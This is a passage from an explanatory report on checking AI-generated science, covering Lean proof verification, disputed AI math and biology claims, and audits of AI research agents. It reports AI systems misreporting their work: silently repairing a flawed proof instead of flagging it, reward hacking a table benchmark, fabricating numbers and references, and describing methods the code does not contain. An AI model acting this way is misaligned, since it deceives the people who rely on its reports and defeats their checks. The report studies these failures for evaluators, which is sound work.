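Experts objected to two of the ten results of August 2026 because their proofs relied on ideas that had already been published. One result improves the limit on how tightly balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof hinges on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. The other result shows that some groups, a kind of algebraic object, lack a property called soficity. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

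OpenAI said in its press release that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected that wording. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company takes responsibility for the results' correctness, meets the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. OpenAI also argued in its announcement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. This argument doesn't address the critics' question about whose ideas the proof used.

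If the proofs hold, the system carried out an instruction to settle the problem. Mathematicians who set such a problem also expect the author to credit the ideas used, but it is unclear whether anyone asked the model to do so. Miller thinks the omissions of credit were deliberate. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit in the paper, and he blames the publicity around it.

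We can't infer the model's goals from the omission alone. The model may have remembered the argument but not its source, worked the argument out afresh, or learned in training that ideas look better without a source. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes an earlier complaint about uncredited ideas in an OpenAI result of May 2026. Even so, we would expect repeated omissions if nobody had asked for citations. Evaluators could ask for them on problems where they know the earlier work, and see whether the omissions stop. They can also grade the model on whether it credits earlier work. Referees in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, assessed citation accuracy alongside correctness and novelty.

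### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

A dispute in biology depended on unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to the enzyme's gene is a row of repeated DNA sequences that resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system.

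Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system with Claude. Anthropic replied in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists could not access them. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic took his work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he now thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the announcement suggested.

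Anthropic's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. Over 21 hours, 950 agents narrowed a huge collection of DNA sequences to 20 candidates, and one agent reported the repeats. The agents seem to have met the request if "new" means unpublished, but if it means unknown to science, Mestre's group was first, assuming his account is right. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, supports him and says that many in the field know about these systems. Anthropic could not have searched private manuscripts, but it might have learned of the earlier work by calling a few specialists.

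The agents had even more discretion over what counted as "interesting", since almost any odd pattern would qualify. The scientists presumably hoped for something useful, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. But nobody yet knows what the system does, so we can't yet say that the finding is useful.

An outside evaluator could separately investigate whether Mestre's files influenced Claude by inspecting the training data, the full prompts and the agents' logs. The evaluator could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded the files. If that model found the system, the search would not have needed his files, but a failure might only mean that the older model was less capable.

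### How well people and machines judge novelty

Someone still has to decide whether a result meets the novelty condition, and researchers would like to give that job to AI. To test how well this works, Bao and colleagues invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas related to their own work. A language model extracted the puzzle and background from each preprint, and the researchers discarded passages that revealed the scientists' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist received five of these and rated their novelty, their feasibility, their probability of being true and the scientist's own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

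Bao and colleagues gave three AI judges the same scoring instructions. None of the judges' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The judges gave most ideas a score slightly above the middle of the scale. All three date from 2025, so newer models may do better, but an evaluator should measure that before relying on them.

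Training on the human ratings helped. The researchers trained a small open model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. On novelty, its biology version was right 69% of the time and its social-science version 64%, compared with 49% for the best ready-made preference model and 50% for guessing.

Scientists do not agree closely with each other either. Bao and colleagues compared reviewers' preferences across 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better. If the papers have a common ranking, and each reviewer independently orders a pair correctly with probability *q*, then *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.61, so *q* is about 0.73. A single reviewer would then get more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, and a majority vote of three would get about one in six wrong. These error rates are only a rough guide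 to judgments of novelty, because the reviewers were judging whole papers.

Larger panels help less if reviewers share a bias, and the survey found one. Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own hypotheses as less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended about two and a half times as much on how likely they thought it was to be true as on how novel they thought it was. A system trained on that willingness would learn to propose familiar ideas, which is a serious drawback when the operators want it to find what experts have missed.

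The participants did not rate importance, and willingness to adopt an idea is a poor measure of it. Experts can agree about an exceptional result. When OpenAI disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, nine leading mathematicians wrote a companion paper on the result's correctness and importance. Most results are less clear-cut, and Bloom calls his choice of 68 interesting problems "a very personal and subjective judgement". The hospital group can check whether a treatment would prevent a quarter of flares, but it should not choose one theory over another because it scored slightly higher with a panel or an AI judge.

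### Ideas that look good on paper

Ratings of an idea also predict little about how it will turn out. In an earlier study, experts in language-processing research judged a language model's ideas to be more novel than those of other experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happens when people carry out such ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a language model or an expert. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

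The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Some of the larger fall may be regression to the mean, since the AI ideas started with higher scores. Regression alone would not put the human ideas ahead, but a reversal among 43 projects is weak evidence. The hospital group should therefore judge importance again after the first experiments, using the condition it wrote down at the start.

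Evaluators can also test novelty in fields where experts will soon reveal their own answers. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* proposes Formula 1 racing and the card game Magic: The Gathering. Models suggested design concepts for the 2026 cars, and the researchers compared these with the innovations that teams revealed before the season. GPT-5.2, the best model, proposed 166 ideas and matched 10 of the 40 real innovations. In Magic, models built decks from a recently updated pool of cards, and the cards they chose more often tended to be the ones that professional players adopted more (a rank correlation of 0.74).

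This kind of test fixes the standard without asking anyone to rate novelty, and the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. It also counts misses, such as the 30 of 40 car innovations that GPT-5.2 failed to match. But it measures whether a model predicts what experts will come up with. A car design better than anything the teams had thought of would score the same as a useless one, so a superhuman system could score badly. Somebody would have to build and race the car to find out which kind of design it was.

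## Checking mathematical results with proof software and experts

Evaluators come closest to checking a superhuman system's work completely in mathematics. Once someone has translated a theorem and its proof into Lean, the language the AI laboratories used for their 2026 releases, a computer can check the proof. Most of the disputes described below concern questions that this check doesn't settle.

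### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. Every term in the statement has a definition, which rests on further definitions down to a few basic notions. The author usually writes the proof as a series of short commands, such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". Lean turns these commands into a proof term, a complete record of the argument. The proof term for "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For "every number has property P", it is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that it has P.

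A small program, the kernel, then checks that the proof term proves the statement. It rejects any term that doesn't, so neither mistakes elsewhere in Lean nor the commands an AI system writes can make it accept an invalid proof.

A proof may also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another treats equivalent objects as equal, and the third, the axiom of choice, allows picking an element from any nonempty collection. An author can add more axioms, but one that contradicts the others makes it possible to prove any statement. Some authors also let Lean trust the output of a compiled program, and this appears as an extra axiom.

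In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof step. Lean gives a warning but treats the step as proved. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the repository for OpenAI's ten August results reports a "sorry" count of zero. This is evidence that no steps are missing, but the count would not reveal an added axiom. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one behind "sorry".

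A successful check certifies that the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. The kernel could have a bug, but an evaluator can run a second, independently written kernel. The false-pass rate for this narrow question is therefore close to zero, however persuasive the system is. That is well below the 0.5% that the hospital group needed when only 5% of its model's claims were true.

### Proving the wrong statement

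Suppose the hospital group wants to show that a treatment never increases the number of flares, and an AI system submits this theorem:

```
theorem never_worse (before after : ℕ) : before - after ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof. In Lean, ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A patient who had two flares before the treatment and three after it satisfies the theorem, and so does a patient who recovered. The theorem is therefore true whether or not the treatment works. If the author had used integers, which include negative numbers, the statement would have been false and Lean would have rejected any attempted proof.

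A theorem can also be true because nothing meets its conditions. Lean will accept a proof that every odd number divisible by 4 is prime, since there are no such numbers. The conflict between conditions is easy to see in this example, but a research theorem may have a dozen conditions, and two of them may conflict in a way that only a specialist would notice.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a similar example with an object that does not exist: the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. Every natural number is such a sum, because it equals itself plus 0. But Lean's function for finding the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a file that defines *n* as this number compiles, and later theorems can use *n* as if it existed.

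These problems also occur at scale. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one book in which the project reported formalising 56% of the target statements. He could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. This is one reader's judgment of one book, but other Lean users made similar complaints. Meta checked whether its translations were faithful, but left most of that checking to other AI systems.

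### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer should begin with the definitions, tracing each term in the main theorem back to Lean's standard mathematical library or to something equally familiar. Testing a definition on simple cases also helps. If the file defines "smooth flow", the reviewer can ask for a Lean proof that water at rest is one. The reviewer can also ask for a proved example of an object that meets all the theorem's conditions. This rules out a theorem that is true only because nothing meets its conditions, like a theorem about odd multiples of 4.

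Next, the reviewer compares the formal statement with both the theorem in the paper and the original problem, because a faithful translation of the theorem is still the wrong result if the theorem solves a different problem. The reviewer then lists the axioms the proof uses. Finally, because files the AI system compiled may not match the source code it provides, the reviewer rebuilds the project from that source code on a clean machine the system cannot reach, using the stated versions of Lean and its library.

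None of these steps requires reading the proof. Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but the theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is greater than 2. A good undergraduate could compare the formal and informal statements. The comparison is much harder when the statement depends on hundreds of lines of new definitions, as it may in geometry or physics. The length of the definitions is therefore a better guide than the length of the proof to how much expert time a formal result will need.

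It is risky to let the system that writes the proof also write the formal statement. For its ten August results, OpenAI had people prepare the manuscripts with the model's help, and the same model then formalised each argument. A system that cannot prove the intended theorem might weaken a definition until it can prove something. Training that rewards any file Lean accepts would favour this habit, even in a system with no hidden goal. The evaluator can prevent this by writing the formal statement before the system starts, as the hospital group did when it wrote its conditions before seeing a theory.

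### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

Even if the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not support the paper published alongside it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that a breakdown can happen. It released a 166-page paper and a repository that, by its own description, contained Lean formalisations of the paper's results.

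Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found at least two differences. One is in a bound on the solution *φ* of an equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *N* is a derivative in a fixed direction on a square whose opposite edges are joined. The paper bounds the size of *φ* and its first *m* derivatives using *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

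To get four, the paper splits *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k* given by a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation magnifies a wave by at most a constant times 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives magnifies it by about |*k*|*ᵐ*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency *k* is no larger than a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4). Multiplying these three bounds gives (1 + |*k*|)^−3, up to a constant, and the sum of this over all pairs of whole numbers is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs *F* to have one more bounded derivative.

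Lean has not checked the bound that the paper states for this step, though the paper's version looks sound. The final theorem doesn't depend on that bound, because the Lean proof uses a weaker one.

The other discrepancy between the paper and the Lean proof is larger. In arguing that two solutions must be the same, the paper bounds the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. Its bound uses only a measure of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also uses the gradient of that difference. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof uses a simpler property of the operator and a different inequality. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every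 moment.

The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches, and it found each of these two in about three minutes. They told it in their prompts that they were worried about mistranslation, which might encourage a model to find some. But the paper's formulas and the Lean code are public, and the researchers checked the differences by hand.

They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean verified one of them and the paper presents the other, at least in part. The theorem would still be proved, but referees would need to check the proof in the paper.

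Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to how AI systems translate proofs. A system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. To demonstrate this, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and they asked the model to translate that argument into Lean code that compiled. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

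Nobody could have fulfilled that request, because a faithful version of a wrong argument does not compile. The repaired proof helps a user who wanted to know whether the theorem is true, but a user who wanted the argument checked needed to be told that it was wrong. Training a system only to produce code that Lean accepts does not reward it for mentioning the repair, even if its operators would want it to. Evaluators can test for this by planting an error in a proof and checking whether the system reports it.

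Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their proof concerns definitions of the form "the least number such that…", where no algorithm can decide in every case whether the number exists. But the result covers an infinite family of cases and doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate. A translator can request a proof from the author that the number exists, or report that it cannot tell. Human mathematicians have no general method for deciding these cases either. In practice, the result means that evaluators should not accept a translator that always returns an answer.

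### From ten problems to 722 manuscripts

Without a formalisation, evaluators depend on experts reading the proof. In February 2026 the First Proof project set AI systems ten research problems from its authors' specialised fields. The authors had already solved all ten, and at least a couple had been open for years before that. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten and publishing its attempts. Each attempt had to be a complete argument, and OpenAI noted that its correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Having the authors' solutions was not enough to verify an attempt, because it might take a different route, so somebody still had to check every step.

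Eight months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published far more proofs than any group of experts could read quickly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts came from posing about 4,000 problems to the model and form 372 families. Each family may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems. The model may have solved some of the others too, since OpenAI published only results that it considered significant.

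Most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Exceptions included a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which people edited for readability, and a case of the Hodge conjecture.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. If each manuscript has one main result, this matches the 300 formalised results that OpenAI reported at about the same time and leaves about 420 manuscripts without a formalisation. OpenAI acknowledged that unformalised results might contain errors, and a representative said that about half the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

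Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, correcting some proofs and clarifying assumptions, claims and links between results in others. The company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, and it keeps earlier versions public.

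The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total. This is a lower bound on the share that needed changes, because few outsiders had had time to read any of them. Correcting the errors openly was good practice, but an audit that finds an invalid argument within a day of publication could have found it before. The three withdrawals also show why the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the evidence, since one mistake can invalidate several papers that build on one another.

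A faithful formalisation would have exposed the sign error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that depended on it. But a translator that corrected the sign without reporting it would have produced a valid proof and left the mistake in the manuscript. So even for the 300 formalised results, readers should trust the theorem more than the manuscript's text.

### The dispute over readability

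Many mathematicians objected to the state of the manuscripts. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one prominent result and got the reply that the result was a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence because she mentions no specific error that the model found.

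The Navier–Stokes paper had already drawn the same complaint. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, but that Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

Others considered the results more important than the writing. Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who produced one of the October proofs would get "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). There is a reasonable case for publishing difficult proofs early, because specialists can start on them at once and know from a valid formalisation that the effort is worthwhile. OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases,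 and said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding the results.

In late September, the advisory group of mathematicians that had asked laboratories to publish their prompts also recommended that they release results promptly and, where possible, through established academic channels. It wanted them to disclose the model's name and the computing costs, and not to use results as marketing. OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published an average computing cost but did not name the model, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that it withheld the computing time for individual problems.

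The advice to publish promptly also conflicts somewhat with the demand for readable papers, since rewriting hundreds of proofs would take months. Releasing the papers in smaller batches might have met both aims better. A laboratory could publish the full list of results and their Lean files immediately, then add each paper once someone outside the project has managed to read it.

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes other arrangements that OpenAI tried later in October. For a result that overturned a standard assumption about how hard some computing problems are, OpenAI released the model's output and asked an outside group to explain it. The group, which included the researchers who had first proposed the assumption, also had to make sure that earlier work received credit. OpenAI let an outside committee decide when to release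 its physics results.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium Prize problem about it, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object in four-dimensional space-time and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of existence. According to the announcement, which Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model produced a written proof on 9 September and OpenAI finished formalising it on 16 October. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists led by David Gross. They would not release it until they were convinced it was correct. The advisory group of mathematicians called for its immediate release.

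The committee had a reasonable motive for the delay, because a false proof of that length could waste many specialists' time. But OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so people could believe it before outsiders were able to test it. Publishing the formalisation on the first day, with a warning that nobody had yet reviewed it, would have served readers better.

The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November and published the formalisation, which has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked whether the formalisation matched the problem. They said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand it", and withheld it at first, but released it after further criticism. Their approach was sound in principle, since people who cannot follow a 1,147-page proof may still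 be able to compare a formal statement with the problem it is supposed to solve.

Woit's main objection concerns that comparison. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official problem statement by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has at least one limit, but there may be several. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the odd-numbered terms give the limit 0 and the even-numbered terms give the limit 1. A compactness proof in physics may likewise leave open which theory the approximations lead to and what properties it has.

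The official statement does allow such an argument if other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms of quantum field theory. Woit says OpenAI has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper states it doesn't prove a mass gap or show that the limit is unique as the volume of space grows to infinity. On this evidence, OpenAI seems to have overstated its result by calling it part of the prize problem.

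Woit's reading calls for some caution, because Jaffe sat on the committee that judged the existence part proved. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which doesn't necessarily mean that it meets the terms of the prize. Specialists can now settle the question by checking in the published code whether the formal theorem includes enough of the axioms. Within hours of its release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of the proof.

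OpenAI had also announced a proof that a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles, exists. The committee's November assessment did not cover that claim. Woit suspected that the claim referred to a theory inconsistent with experiments, and he called the publicity fraudulent. As with the Erdős announcement of October 2025, overstated publicity is evidence about the company but gives evaluators little information about the model.

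### What remains for experts

When a result has a Lean proof, most of the remaining doubt about its correctness is about whether the formal statement matches the paper's meaning. If 3% of the 300 formalised results from October had a mismatch, nine papers would claim a theorem that Lean never checked, and running Lean again would not find them. Experts should therefore check definitions and statements before proofs. An AI system can help by listing differences between the paper and the formal version, as GPT-6 Astra did for Hansen's team, but Meta's textbooks show the risk of leaving the whole comparison to AI.

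Experts also have to judge whether the written argument is correct, unless someone has shown that the formal proof follows it step by step. Lean cannot check whether a result is new or important, and it could not have found the missing citations in two of the August proofs. A valid proof also does not show how the system produced it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the work.

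A valid Lean proof is weak evidence about a system's goals, since a system with a hidden objective could submit the same file as an honest one. Evaluators learn more from how the system handles the translation of the original claim into Lean, such as whether it admits that it changed a definition or could not prove the claim as stated.

For the hospital group, whose theory has no such certificate, Lean could verify little more than a formula in the statistical analysis.

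## Checking empirical results by rerunning the work and by experiment

The hospital group's bacterial theory rests on published papers, patients' records and a statistical analysis. The group can learn a good deal about the theory before the three-year trial ends. In rough order of cost, it can check whether:

1. the references exist and support the claims that cite them;
2. the reported numbers match the logs of the analysis;
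3. the code does what the text describes;
4. the analysis gives the same result when someone else runs it;
5. an independent group gets the same result from a new experiment;
6. a prediction that the model made beforehand comes true.

The first check can cost a few cents, while the last may take years. A false theory can pass the first four because they compare the model's report with existing papers, data and code. Only the last two collect new evidence about patients.

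### Checking the report against its own sources

A program can look up every reference in scholarly databases. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Russinovich and colleagues, who did this for a few cents per paper. Roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers at two leading computer science conferences had at least two references that were probably fabricated, and peer reviewers had passed all of those papers. The databases have gaps, so a person should check each reference the program can't find, since it may be a real article in an obscure journal. A real reference may also fail to support the claim that cites it, and checking that requires reading the cited passage, which takes much longer.

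Comparing the reported numbers with the logs catches results that no analysis produced. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve automated experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Readers can rarely spot such problems from the paper alone. The same article cites a test by Luo and colleagues on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right about half the time. Audits based only on the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, while audits with access to the logs, code and other working files were right 81.5% of the time. The hospital group should therefore insist on receiving the working files before it agrees to evaluate anything.

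AI systems can quickly compare the code with the text, but they may raise many false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an automated auditor flagged 87.7% of defective scientific programs and 68.7% of correct ones. If half of all programs are defective, 56% of those it flags are defective, which is barely better than chance. Under the same assumption, 28% of the programs it doesn't flag are defective, so a pass from this auditor is more informative than a warning.

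Rerunning the analysis on a clean machine exposes missing files, undisclosed settings and scores that nobody can reproduce, but it also repeats every mistake in the code. If the model's program counts some patients twice, the rerun will too. A statistician who writes a new analysis of the same records is more likely to notice the error.

### An audit of 75 AI-written papers

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) at Google Cloud applied several of these checks to five AI research systems, including their own, also called ScientistOne. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers.

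For the audit, the researchers reran each paper's code to see whether it gave the reported score, and searched four databases for every reference. They also had AI judges look for code that broke the rules of the task, and for method sections that described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code. The judges decided by majority vote.

| System | Scores that did not reproduce | Papers with rule-breaking code | References not found | Papers whose method did not match the code |
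|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware.

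Simpler checks would have missed some of the failures. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79. The higher number was in the logs, but for a different experiment, so only a rerun of the submitted code could show that it was wrong. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the true one but described an algorithm that its code did not contain. Another paper by the same system reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1. It had defined its own measure and used it consistently, so a reader who checked only the argument would have found little to object to.

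The table makes two of the systems look worse than they were. Meng and colleagues attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking to a mismatch between its instructions and the benchmark, and advise against comparing it with the others on the two checks that used AI judges. AutoResearchClaw's three missing references were all to the same real paper, cited under a wrong title that came from a file its developers had supplied.

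ScientistOne did best, or tied for best, on every check. This is less impressive because its developers designed it to meet the standard behind the audit and adapted the four rival systems to the benchmark themselves. A later summary, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), calls it an experimental research prototype.

One of ScientistOne's zeros also omits a failure. On a problem about arranging data in tables, three systems raised their scores with the same trick of moving values between columns. The benchmark's scoring program checked the number of rows and characters but not whether each value was still in the right column. Most of the five AI judges flagged the trick in AI-Researcher's code, but only two flagged it in DeepScientist's and one in ScientistOne's, so the table counts one violation instead of three. Meng and colleagues disclose this and say the true failure rates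 are probably higher than those they report.

This was reward hacking. Rerunning the code could not have revealed it, because the code did get the score that DeepScientist's paper reported. An evaluator could find it only by asking what the score was supposed to measure.

### Reproducible work with a bad conclusion

A paper can also be honest and reproducible without answering its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

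An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The agents could not look up the answers, because the original papers weren't public. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

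The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was not the problem, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments without help and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result, but the main agent had caught all five before the final draft. So these papers would probably have done well on the first four checks.

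They failed because their conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside the tabular model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The graders also found the writing very hard to follow, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

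The agents gave up attractive claims when the tests contradicted them, which suggests that they lacked judgement more than they sought approval. But the set-up may have contributed to the weak conclusions. The agents had to deliver a paper even if they had no answer, which may have pushed them towards publishing a negative result.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. An agent that could answer 30% of such questions would still fail on both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but it reused one of the two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model of the time,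 because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. The study is good evidence that reproducible work can be poor science, but weak evidence about what the best systems can do now.

### Which statements are most often wrong

Biological research with another system, Kosmos from the company Edison Scientific, shows a similar gap between analysis and interpretation. Kosmos takes a data set and a broad goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked scientists to test each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers the system had relied on.

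They found that 79.4% of the 102 statements were accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements about data analysis, 82.1% for those about the literature, and only 57.9% for those that interpreted the findings. These percentages imply that there were 55, 28 and 19 statements of the three types, so the rate for interpretation is based on 11 accurate statements out of 19, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. The developers also chose the three reports themselves, as representative examples.

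A theory of a disease is an interpretation, so the weakest category matters most to the hospital group. Errors also accumulate, because each discovery that Kosmos describes involves about 25 claims, according to Mitchener and colleagues. If 79.4% of the claims are accurate, about five will be wrong on average, and the conclusion may depend on one of them.

In a study of mice whose brains had cooled, Kosmos's measurements of the changes in brain chemistry matched the original scientists' almost exactly. Kosmos then ruled out the possibility that the brain was making new nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of recycling old ones. But the data recorded only the amount of each substance, and telling the two processes apart requires measuring how fast each one runs. Rerunning the analysis would have confirmed every number without revealing the faulty inference.

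### New data and new experiments

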